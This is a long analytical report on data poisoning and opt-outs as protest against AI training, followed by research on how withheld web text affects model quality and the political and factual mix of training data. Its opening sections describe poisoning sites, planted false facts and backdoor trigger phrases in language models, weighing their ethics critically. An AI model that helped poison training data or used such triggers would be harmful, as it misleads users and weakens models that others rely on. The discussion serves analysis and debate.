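The weakness the study found could still matter if campaigns grow. Filters that check only the form of a document will let through any amount of fluent, false text. Checking content is difficult to automate. When the researchers gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators, the models often disagreed with them about which documents had defects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also watch for sites that protesters have publicly identified, because developers can exclude those sites whatever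 their pages contain.

### Whether protesters should poison data

Supporters of poisoning argue that creators have few other ways to resist. Developers can ignore an opt-out without anyone finding out, but training on poisoned work can damage their models. Supporters also argue that Nightshade affects only people who train on a picture without permission, and that those people can avoid it by asking.

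Data poisoning does not fit well with the philosopher John Rawls's influential account of civil disobedience. Rawls described a public, non-violent breach of the law, committed for reasons of conscience to change a law or policy, by people who accept the legal consequences. Poisoning works best when nobody can tell which material is false, and the people who do it are often anonymous. An artist who alters their own picture may not be breaking any law, so using Nightshade is closer to self-defence. Publicity would help with that, because poisoning can only deter a company that knows about it. If an artist announces that a portfolio is poisoned and the company stays away, the artist has kept the work out of training without damaging anything.

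Poison can also harm those who would have respected a refusal. The Poison Fountain site studied by Zhang and colleagues returned poison at every address, including the one where a crawler looks for robots.txt. The Nepenthes site left its maze of generated pages open to all crawlers. Crawlers that obey robots.txt, such as Common Crawl's, therefore found no rule on either site barring them from the generated pages. A site owner who wants to poison only crawlers that ignore robots.txt could use the file to forbid access to the poisoned pages.

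Poisoning may also harm developers whom the protesters aren't targeting. Small teams and academic researchers depend on free datasets such as Common Crawl and FineWeb, while a large company can pay for better filters or license clean data. If poisoning ever became widespread, it could weaken open models more than the commercial ones that most protesters object to, and strengthen the companies that can afford to do without the open web.

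Poisoning would also hurt users, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns. Faulty code from a chatbot can harm the programmer who accepts it and the people who later rely on the program, though none of them scraped anyone's website. False search answers also affect people immediately, before the developer has lost anything. The rabies story was absurd enough to do little harm, but the same method would work for a false claim about a medicine.

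Poison Fountain's organisers would reply that such harms are small beside the danger that AI poses to humanity. That argument works only if poisoning would slow AI development or make it safer, and the evidence gives little reason to expect either. The amounts of poisoned data found so far are tiny, and a model with undetected faults could be more dangerous than a reliable one if people trust both equally. Backdoors are even harder to defend. If a trigger phrase makes a model comply with harmful requests, anyone who learns the phrase can use it, including people with no interest in the protest.

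The case for poisoning is therefore strongest when artists alter their own work and say so openly. Glaze is the easiest to justify, because it protects a style without making the model worse at anything else. Nightshade is more debatable, because a model it damages can also work worse for users who did nothing wrong. Planting false facts where people look for information is much harder to excuse, even when the target is a company that ignored every request not to use people's data.

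## Measuring what a model loses when data is withheld

One person's writing is a tiny part of a large training set. Suppose someone has posted a million tokens, about as much text as eight novels. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens, so that person's posts could make up at most one ten-millionth of the total. *Back to the basics of data leverage* illustrates the effect of scale with invented figures. One of ten contributors to a dataset might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, while one of ten million might raise it by a thousandth of a percentage point.

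A group that wants to damage a model therefore needs to know what would happen if much more text disappeared.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and the amount of text used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

```
L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b
```

- `L` is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 nats.
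- `N` is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model.
- `D` is the number of tokens in the training text.
- `E` is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.
- `A`, `a`, `B` and `b` are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. They determine how fast the loss falls as the model or the dataset grows.

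Only the last term depends on the amount of data, so it is the only one that changes when people withhold text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the constants Hoffmann's team had published were wrong. Besiroglu's team recovered the data from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its software had stopped before reaching the best fit. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a more detailed formula to the recovered data.

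The table shows, for both sets of constants, the effect of removing text at random from a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. The 8% case matters most because opt-outs had removed about that share of English web text by January 2025.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| B/D^b with 10 trillion tokens | 0.08125 | 0.03663 |
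| B/D^b with 9.2 trillion tokens | 0.08320 | 0.03776 |
| Rise in loss if 8% disappears | 0.00195 | 0.00113 |
| Rise in loss if half disappears | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Rise in loss if 90% disappears | 0.075 | 0.048 |
| Rise in loss if one person's million tokens disappear | 0.000000002 | 0.000000001 |

Removing 8% of the text would raise the loss by between 0.001 and 0.002 nats. A model that typically gave the right token a probability of 50% would then give it about 49.9%.

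A developer could compensate for the missing data with a slightly larger model. The two versions of the formula imply that a 70-billion-parameter model would need 4% to 7% more parameters. Training wouldn't take more computing power, because the larger model would train on less text, but running it would cost a little more.

These figures extrapolate well beyond the evidence for the formula, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained on at most 500 billion tokens. They may also be too high for a developer with unused text. The Olmo 3 team used only about half of its web tokens, so it could have replaced a missing 8% with pages it had left out, with some loss of quality.

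### Why averages can hide a loss

The formula treats all tokens as interchangeable, which would be reasonable if text disappeared at random. But suppose every source on one small subject withdraws, and the subject makes up one ten-thousandth of the text. Even if the model's loss on that subject rose by a whole nat, its overall loss would rise by only 0.0001 nats. People who ask about the subject would still notice the difference.

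The websites that withdraw their data are far from a random sample. Lawenda found that popular websites opt out many times as often as unranked ones, and professional publishers of news, science and medicine are prominent among the sites that refuse.

Models seem especially likely to lose obscure facts when data is withheld. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of a test of little-known facts, dropped every question whose source pages were on sites that had used the opt-outs of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This removed 809 of the 2,664 questions, or 30.4%, a much larger share than the 8% of tokens. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because other sites may also contain the answers, but the paper notes that some answers might be on very few websites.

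### Early simulations with film ratings

Researchers studied data strikes on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, before they turned to language models. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes using a million film ratings from 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. The strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the site, which then ranked films for them by average rating, as it would for a new user. The researchers also simulated boycotts, in which people deleted their ratings and stopped using the site.

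To measure the damage, the study calculated what share of the films each user had rated four stars or higher appeared at the top of that user's list. With everyone's data, the share was 77.4%. A boycott by a random 30% of users cut it to 53.9%, mainly because the people who had left no longer received recommendations. A strike by the same number of users cut it only to 76.7%.

The strike had destroyed half the benefit of personalisation, since a system with none would have scored only 1.4 points below the full one. The researchers argued that such small margins can be worth a lot of money, and cited an estimate that personalisation brought Netflix $1 billion in revenue.

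The strike was less effective against a larger dataset. With 20 million ratings, a strike by 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation. The difference between the datasets was greatest for users who hadn't joined the strike. They lost 25.4% of the benefit in the small dataset but only 4.2% in the large one. In the large dataset, 77% of users would have had to strike to do them the same harm.

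Most of the damage in the large dataset therefore came from the strikers' own recommendations getting worse. This has no close equivalent in chatbots, because a person who opts out of training still gets answers from the same model as everyone else. A strike against a language model has to make it worse for other people, and that effect shrank most as the dataset grew.

When people with similar tastes went on strike, the damage fell more heavily on others like them. A strike by half of the women in the dataset made the system's results 0.38% worse for the remaining women and 0.09% worse for men. A strike by half of the horror fans hurt other horror fans about seven times as much as it hurt everyone else. These effects were all below 1%, but they suggest that a group can have more influence within its own field than its size implies. Vincent and colleagues later included this idea in their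 2021 framework, where they suggest that organisers target particular data or recruit people whose data is especially valuable.

### The data compliance gap

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of opt-outs on language models directly. It introduced the term "data compliance gap" for the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and an otherwise identical model trained only on data whose owners have not opted out. The gap can vary with model size, training length and task.

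The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl's archive. The dataset included many pages from sites that opted out after Common Crawl collected the pages. The researchers removed every page from sites that, in January 2025, blocked at least one of about a dozen AI crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens, including text from the BBC, the New York Times, WebMD and Stack Exchange. The mix of subjects changed little, although the share of news and science fell and the share of personal blogs rose.

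They then trained one model on each version of the collection. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. For a third model, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, to simulate the whole news industry opting out. This removed about another 4% of the tokens. The table shows results for four of the ten general tests and the overall average, in per cent.

| Test | All data | Opted-out sites removed | News publishers removed too |
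|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: difficult school science questions | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| LAMBADA: predicting the last word of a passage | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande: working out what a pronoun refers to | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

The averages show no loss from complying with opt-outs. They also don't show that compliance helps, because the compliant model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande. Without that test, the model trained on all the data would be ahead by 0.3 points. On ARC-Challenge, the model with the least varied data did best, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

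Some of the tests could hardly have detected a loss, because a model that has learned almost nothing about a subject can't get much worse at it when sources are withheld. All three models scored between 20% and 21% on a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers each, about what they would get by guessing.

The researchers also trained the models on equal amounts of text, drawn from a far larger supply. The experiment therefore tested whether opt-outs had made the mix of text worse, not whether they had left too little of it. The scaling law addresses quantity, and together the two approaches suggest that neither effect was large for general English text in January 2025.

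### How copies replace the originals

Most surprisingly, removing the news publishers did not lower scores even on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where newspapers should be most useful. Fan and colleagues attribute this to other sites that republish their articles or report the same facts.

In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or tokens with a New York Times page. After the researchers removed every site that had opted out, including the newspaper's own, the figure was still 0.267%. Some of the matching text was on personal blogs that had reposted whole articles.

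Sites that block AI crawlers also copied text from public sources. Medical Xpress, one such news site, had published a Stanford University press release that an open health website also carried. A model loses nothing when a site withholds text that the site took from a public source.

The team also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles. The model trained on all the data answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% for the compliant model. The researchers describe this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a 1.4-point difference on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, and guessing would score 25%. The evidence for less copying is somewhat better. When the researchers gave each model the start of an article, the longest stretch reproduced word for word was about 8% shorter for the compliant model. A newspaper that mainly wants to stop a chatbot from reciting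 its articles may therefore gain something from opting out, even if doing so does not make the chatbot less knowledgeable.

### Where Fan and colleagues found losses

On a separate test of factual knowledge, the compliant model did noticeably worse in two categories. One covered facts that usually appear in tables, lists or databases. The other contained "adversarial" questions, whose writers had altered true statements to mislead a model. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical sites supply much of the structured material and that newspapers help a model recognise false claims, but they did not test either explanation separately.

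To find out which subjects mattered, the researchers took a compliant model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. One version continued with compliant text only. Each of the others also trained on the withheld text from major news sites, medical sites, or mathematics and science sites.

Only the medical text made a clear difference, raising the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0% and the score on public health and scientific claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the biomedical score fell slightly and the other rose slightly, so the evidence for this finding comes mainly from the longer run. Across the whole factual test, restoring withheld text made less difference after longer training.

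The researchers also added back far more text from medical sites (about 10 billion tokens) than from mathematics and science sites (1.4 billion) or news sites (1 billion). Medical knowledge may be unusually hard to replace, or the other two additions may have been too small to have a visible effect.

The researchers acknowledge that their models were small. Larger models memorise more, which could make the loss of a page more or less serious. A large model might learn a rare fact from that page alone, or it might pick up the same fact from a copy elsewhere. The science test mostly required recall, so it couldn't show whether withheld text helps models to reason. The results also describe the web as it was in January 2025. Publishers have continued to opt out since then, and the list of 1,158 news sites did not cover the whole industry.

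### Apertus and opt-outs applied to old pages

A Swiss project has shown that developers can honour opt-outs in a much larger model. For *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They took the million websites that supplied the most English text and the million that supplied the most text in other languages, and downloaded the robots.txt files that were still available in January 2025. If a site blocked any of the AI crawlers on their list, they removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013.

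| Collection | Tokens before | Tokens after | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English educational pages | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 8% |
| Pages in other languages | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | 4% |

Most of the loss outside English was in widely used European languages, so opt-outs had taken relatively little from the languages that already had the least text. The 8% figure for English does not independently confirm Fan and colleagues' figure, because the two teams overlap and used the same dataset and list of crawlers.

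The method also overstates what most developers would lose by obeying opt-outs. The Swiss team treated a ban on any listed crawler as a ban on all of them, but a company may obey only the rules that name its own crawler. Of the blocked English documents the team counted, 82% came from sites that banned OpenAI's GPTBot, 64% from sites that banned Common Crawl's CCBot and 44% from sites that banned Anthropic's ClaudeBot. But the team kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file it could not find, and some of those sites' owners may have objected in other ways.

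Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus matched or beat some comparable models on multilingual tests, including models whose developers disclosed little about their data. This shows that compliance is practical at 70 billion parameters. It doesn't measure the compliance gap, because the team did not train a second Apertus with the removed text included. The opt-outs also left far more text than the 15 trillion tokens the project needed.

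### Norwegian books and newspapers

The best evidence that withheld text can matter comes from Norwegian, a smaller language. In 2023, Norwegian rights-holders asked their government for compensation if developers used their work, and the government commissioned the National Library to find out how useful that work was for training a model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which the library ran with two universities and the rights-holders' consent.

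The team built a base dataset of 40 billion words from public sources and an extended one of 82 billion that added books and newspapers controlled by publishers. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset for the same number of steps and compared the two models on 28 tasks. It also further trained the finished base model on particular kinds of publishers' text.

| Text added to the base | Average change in score |
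|---|---|
| Everything in the extended dataset | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

These percentages may not isolate the effect of the added material. The extended dataset also contained about 16 billion more words in other languages, because the team kept the balance between languages constant. The models in the other rows trained for about 16% more steps than the base model, which may account for part of their gains. Comparisons between those rows are fairer because those models all had the same amount of extra training. Newspapers clearly helped much more than novels did.

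Fiction did poorly partly because none of the 28 tasks covered plots or creative writing. Training on fiction did make the model's own writing more varied, and the study doesn't show that fiction is worthless to a developer who wants a model to write stories.

English newspapers made no visible difference in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, while Norwegian newspapers were among the most useful additions in the Norwegian experiment. The models and tests differed, but the most likely reason is that there is much less other Norwegian text. The Norwegian newspapers contained 9 billion words, equal to more than a fifth of the base dataset, whereas the English news sites made up about 4% of Fan and colleagues' dataset.

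The advantage of training on publishers' text nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B may already have learned from so much text that more made little difference, or that its undisclosed training data may have included similar material. If the second explanation is right, the publishers' work was helping both models. Teaching the models to follow instructions, with nearly 5,000 written examples, also narrowed the gap.

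The project then became a small test of a real withdrawal. The team had planned to release the base models, but some rights-holders saw the results and objected to the use of newspapers that earlier agreements had covered. Their objections stopped the release. The team removed about 1 billion words, or 2.5% of the text, and trained new models, which performed about as well as the originals.

### Training only on openly licensed text

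An opt-out system lets developers use anything whose owner has not objected. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard, collecting eight terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one for 1 trillion tokens and the other for 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power.

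This is strong evidence that a useful model doesn't require everyone's text. But the Llama models dated from 2023, and Meta built them with different methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing data. Improvements in training since 2023 could have made up for weaker text. The result also doesn't show that a company could match the best models of 2026 in the same way.

### What developers can replace

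Text is easy to replace when many people have written down the same thing. A national newspaper's report of an election result has hundreds of substitutes, but a regional newspaper's measurements of a local flood or a specialist's notes on a rare disease may have none. Text in languages with few published books and newspapers may also be hard to replace.

Retrieval can also make up for text missing from the training data. Fan and colleagues tested their models without web search, so even the losses they found might not be visible to users of a chatbot that can search medical sites.

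Synthetic text is most useful where software can check it. A developer can have a model write thousands of programming exercises, run the answers and keep those that work. So if programmers withhold ordinary code, AI developers can increasingly produce their own. Facts about the world are harder to replace. A model can rephrase a flood report in a hundred ways, as the Olmo 3 team did with Wikipedia passages, but it can't work out how high the river rose unless someone recorded it.

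Synthetic text can also contain withheld material. If an older model was trained on a newspaper before the owner opted out, a developer can use that model to generate training text for a new one. The new dataset could then include some of the newspaper's reporting without containing any of its pages.

Licensed data is a more complete substitute because the buyer gets the original text, as Google and OpenAI did from Stack Overflow. Small developers may not be able to afford a licence, so the same refusal can hurt them more than it hurts large ones.

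*Back to the basics of data leverage* accepts that AI companies will use licensed, private and synthetic data to depend less on the public. It argues that this shifts people's bargaining power towards scarce data rather than abolishing it. It expects evaluation data, such as specialists' judgements, to be especially powerful in the short term. The questions dropped from *SimpleQA Verified* show that withholding data can already affect evaluation, though the material lost in that case was factual rather than expert judgement.

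Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how much synthetic text reduces the compliance gap in 2026. Such a test would need three models that differ only in their training data: one trained on everything, one trained without the withheld text, and one trained with synthetic text in its place. The researchers would also have to generate the synthetic text with a model that had never learned from the withheld text. Otherwise, the synthetic text could pass on information from the withheld text, and the test would not show whether developers can do without it.

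## Measuring whose material remains

A model may score as well as before on general tests even though its training text comes from a different mix of people. By January 2025, opt-outs covered about 8% of the tokens in a large collection of English educational pages. Some kinds of publisher opt out far more often than others, so these losses change the mix in a way that losing 8% at random would not.

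### The selection formula

Suppose that a group's material makes up a share `p` of a dataset, and that the group withholds a fraction `w` of that material. If nobody else leaves, the group's new share is:

```
p(1 - w) / (1 - pw)
```

A group's remaining share is the amount it still supplies divided by what remains of the whole dataset. If a group has 10% of the text and withholds half of it, its share falls to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. A group with 90% that withholds half still has 81.8%, but everyone else's share nearly doubles, from 10% to 18.2%.

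Usually the others withhold something too. If they withhold a fraction `v` of their material, the group's new share is:

```
p(1 - w) / (p(1 - w) + (1 - p)(1 - v))
```

When both groups refuse at the same rate (`w` = `v`), their shares of the remaining text stay the same, however much text disappears.

Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, reports that among 9,611 news and media publishers, 47% of those rated high for factual accuracy restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those rated low. The table puts these rates into the formula for two imaginary collections of news. It assumes that all outlets are the same size and that a restriction removes everything an outlet has published.

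| | Half high-factual, half low-factual | 90% high-factual, 10% low-factual |
|---|---|---|
| High-factual text left, out of 100 tokens | 26.5 | 47.7 |
| Low-factual text left | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| New high-factual share | 36.6% | 83.8% |
| New low-factual share | 63.4% | 16.2% |

In the second collection, the low-factual share grows by more than half although the low-rated outlets have published nothing new.

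The weakest assumption behind these results is that every site supplies the same amount of text. Zhu's rates count sites, not tokens, so a national newspaper counts the same as a blog with fifty posts. If the outlets that restrict crawlers had published twice as much text as the others, the low-factual share in the second collection would be 20.8% instead of 16.2%. Large news sites do seem to have withheld a lot of text. *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits*, a summary of *Consent in Crisis*, reports that the news sites supplying the most text restricted 3% of their tokens in April 2023 and 45% a year later.

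Zhu's 47% also includes outlets that refuse only one company. According to the same summary, the sites that restricted OpenAI's crawler held more than 25% of the tokens from the largest sources in the C4 dataset, while those that restricted Cohere's or Meta's held less than 5%. Developers can therefore end up with different mixes of material even if they all obey every opt-out.

### News outlets that refuse

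*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets for factual accuracy and political leaning. The reputable sites had high factual ratings and were politically close to the centre or pro-science. The misinformation sites had low factual ratings and labels such as "conspiracy-pseudoscience". The study left out sites in between, so its results compare only the two ends of the scale.

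They then checked whether each site's robots.txt file completely banned any of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of reputable sites banned at least one crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were also more likely to have no file at all. Among all working sites, the rates were 57.8% and 6.7%.

Archived copies of the files show that the gap widened over time. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites banned at least one AI crawler. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 4.6% to 9.2% over the same period.

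Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar gap using bans on GPTBot alone. They studied the million most visited websites, according to Google Chrome data, and collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Study | What counts as refusing | High factual rating | Low factual rating |
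|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | A full ban on at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | A full ban on GPTBot | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Zhu | A restriction on at least one AI crawler | 47% | 8% |

Only 8.4% of outlets with a mixed factual rating banned GPTBot, a rate much closer to that of the lowest-rated outlets than the highest-rated. The bans therefore remove mainly the most reliable outlets from the pool of available news.

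Ban rates also varied widely with political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of neutral outlets banned GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. These figures suggest that bans shift the remaining news to the right as well as away from the centre.

A second measure of political leaning also shows websites in the centre banning GPTBot more often than those at the extremes, but it doesn't show the gap between left and right found in the ratings of outlets. The researchers took this measure from an older study that had linked half a million Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and scored websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them. Among about 15,200 of these websites, 18.5% of those with a politically balanced audience banned GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared overwhelmingly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared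 overwhelmingly by Republicans.

The gap between the centre and the extremes is also recent. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 2.6% of websites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of the others banned CCBot.

### Blocks outside robots.txt

All of these figures come from robots.txt, and the results differ when researchers test how servers respond. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under an ordinary name and then under the name of an AI crawler. If the site answered only the ordinary request, they counted it as blocking the crawler.

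By this measure, servers at 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot. In robots.txt, 42.2% of reputable sites banned it, but only 3.0% of misinformation sites did. A reader who saw only the robots.txt files would greatly overestimate how open misinformation sites are to this crawler.

Reputable and misinformation sites differed more in how often they blocked Anthropic-AI, an older Anthropic crawler name, at 18.0% and 10.2% respectively. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues don't explain why so many misinformation sites block crawlers without mentioning them in robots.txt. The sites' hosting companies or security services may do the blocking, which would make it another form of delegated consent.

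### Ratings, popularity and shared owners

Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least two of them took their factual ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Those ratings are human judgements, mostly of English-language outlets, and they also reflect whether a site cites sources and is open about how it is run. A company with editors and lawyers tends to do well on those criteria and is also more likely to have someone who maintains robots.txt. Professional management may therefore account for part of the link between accuracy and refusal.

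Popularity may also explain why reputable outlets refuse more often. Among the thousand most visited websites, 25.2% banned GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million. In Lawenda's European survey, popular sites still opted out more often after he adjusted for country, platform and use of Cloudflare. If reputable outlets are more popular, accuracy may have little to do with their refusals.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity can't be the whole explanation, because the popularity of refusing sites in their two groups differed beyond roughly the top 10,000. But they didn't compare reputable and misinformation sites of equal popularity, and their data suggest that popularity matters. Of the 14 misinformation sites they could reach in the top 10,000, four (29%) banned an AI crawler. That is about four times the rate for all working misinformation sites but only half the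 rate for reputable ones, and four sites are too few to settle the question.

An owner may also make one decision for several sites. The study's three longest lists of banned crawlers, with 54 each, belonged to newspapers in Arkansas and neighbouring Tennessee. In July 2024, 26 reputable sites changed a partial restriction on Perplexity's crawler to a full ban. The researchers attribute this to news reports that the crawler had ignored robots.txt, but one newspaper chain updating a shared file could have produced the same change.

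A reliable newspaper's articles are missing whether it refused because it was careful, popular or part of a chain, but the reason helps predict which sites will refuse in future. If popularity drives refusal, misinformation sites will start to refuse as they grow, and small reliable outlets will stay available.

### What changed in FineWeb

Because opt-outs show only what publishers want, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared versions of the FineWeb training dataset to see what was left after crawling and filtering. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, a large relative drop in a very small part of the dataset.

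They also report that highly partisan websites gained ground, but give three sets of figures that don't match.

| Part of the paper | Period | Change reported for highly partisan websites |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 2020 to 2025 | Right from 19.3% to 24.8%, left from 18.9% to 22.4% |
| Political content | 2020 to 2025 | Both together from 27.7% to 31.0% |
| Discussion | Before and after 2023 | Left up by 54.6%, right up by 43.5%, balanced websites down by 11.3% |

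In the first row, the two sides' combined share grows from 38.2% to 47.2%, well above the figures in the second row. The paper doesn't say what these percentages are shares of. They can't be shares of all the text in FineWeb, because most of it comes from websites that nobody has rated politically. The first row probably uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and the second the Twitter scores. The last row gives relative changes over a different period. All three rows show a change in the same direction, but none reliably measures its size.

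These results also don't show that refusals caused the change, a conclusion Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explicitly avoid. Very few sites banned CCBot before 2023, so a comparison that starts in 2020 includes about three years in which opt-outs could have had little effect. Partisan websites may have published more over that time, or Common Crawl may have sampled them more heavily. A better test would follow the same outlets through successive crawls and compare those that banned CCBot with similar ones that didn't.

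To see what a more partisan dataset might contain, the researchers looked for words that appeared in the same sentence unusually often. "Immigrant" often appeared with "detention" on websites with a left-wing audience and with "illegal" on those with a right-wing audience. Finding out whether such differences affect a model's answers requires testing the model.

The study's most reassuring result is that the share of FineWeb's text that software graded as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. It rose even though more than 20% of the tokens sampled from pre-2024 versions of FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, came from websites that had since banned CCBot from those pages. (The sample covered only the million most visited websites, which refuse more often than others, so the 20% figure doesn't contradict the 8% that Fan and colleagues found.)

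Other websites evidently supplied enough text of the same kind. But the grading software scores how educational a passage is, not whether it is true or who wrote it, so a fluent explanation from a content farm could replace one from a university without lowering the score. The result is consistent with a change in whose material remains.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers could correct some of this imbalance by measuring which kinds of site refuse and adjusting how heavily they sample the rest. In the example with equal starting shares, using the remaining high-factual text about 1.7 times as often as the low-factual text would restore the balance. This adjustment is technically modest, since the Olmo 3 recipe included its best pages seven times. But the reliable outlets that remain may cover different places and subjects from those that refused.

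A developer can also license material that publishers withhold. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde all allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while refusing other companies' crawlers. Their refusals changed the mix of training data mainly for developers without a deal.

### Training and search

A publisher that refuses to let AI companies train on its articles may still want them to appear in AI search, which can bring readers to its site. Zhu compared how often the same publishers restricted the same company's training and search crawlers. Restrictions on training crawlers were 18 percentage points more common than restrictions on search crawlers among outlets with a high factual rating, but only 4 points more common among those with a low rating. Outlets with high ratings are therefore scarcer in training data than in search results.

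FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent*, a consultancy's study of large publishers, found the same preference on a smaller scale. It counted 39 publishers that fully blocked GPTBot and 16 that fully blocked OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot.

The tools available to publishers affected the size of the gap. According to Zhu, it grew to about 18 points after OpenAI named GPTBot in August 2023, which gave publishers an obvious training crawler to block. In July 2024 Cloudflare introduced a one-click switch that blocked all AI crawlers together, and restrictions on search began to catch up. Some publishers may have wanted to block search all along but found it too much trouble, while others may have wanted to block only training and blocked search too because the easy option covered both. The timing fits either explanation, so a rise in blocked search crawlers doesn't prove that publishers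 had changed their minds.

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) examines how refusals affect the news that AI search can reach. It tracks 8,082 news and media sites from 2022 to 2025 and counts only bans on the programs that collect or fetch pages for AI answers. Outlets with high factual ratings made up 54.5% of the sites but 85% to 97% of those that banned any given AI service.

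Unlike the other studies, this one gave large sites more weight. It averaged the factual ratings of all the sites a service could still reach, weighting each by its search traffic in 2022. Because the weights were fixed, the average could change only when sites banned the service or let it back in. The news available to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual and moved to the right. The news available to Gemini hardly changed in either respect, even though more sites had banned Gemini than any other service. This shows why counting the sites that refuse can't replace measuring how much each one supplies.

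The answers may change less than the pool of sources behind them. Zhou and colleagues found that the sites Perplexity sent readers to became only slightly less factual over time and remained more factual on average than the sites people reached through ordinary search. Perplexity's system apparently made up for some of the loss by choosing other reliable outlets. The study also used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and it measured visits rather than the text the system read.

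### People who refuse consent

Much less is known about individuals who refuse to let AI developers use their data. The closest evidence comes from people's choices about online tracking and medical records.

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examines the GDPR, a European privacy law that took effect in 2018 and required websites to ask for consent before tracking visitors. The paper uses data from a company that predicted whether visitors to travel websites would buy something. It compares websites in major European countries with websites in countries where the law didn't apply, before and after the GDPR took effect.

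The number of visitors the company could see fell by about 12.5%, but the remaining visitors were 8% more trackable, meaning the company was more likely to see the same visitor again. Advertisers gradually offered more for them, which made up for part of the lost revenue. The company's predictions did not get significantly worse.

Aridor and colleagues think that many of the people who refused had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies, the small files that identify a browser. Each time they returned after deleting them, the data recorded a new visitor, so one person looked like several people who never came back. When they opted out instead, these false visitors disappeared and the remaining data became cleaner. Alternatively, occasional visitors may have trusted the websites less and refused more often. The evidence on advertisers' bids fits the first explanation better.

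The 12.5% figure is based on cookies rather than people, so someone who often deleted cookies would have been counted many times. The study also concerns predictions about shopping, so its results don't establish what would happen to a chatbot. Still, it shows that refusal can raise the value of the data that remains. A developer might benefit in the same way if users who had been feeding a chatbot nonsense in protest opted out instead.

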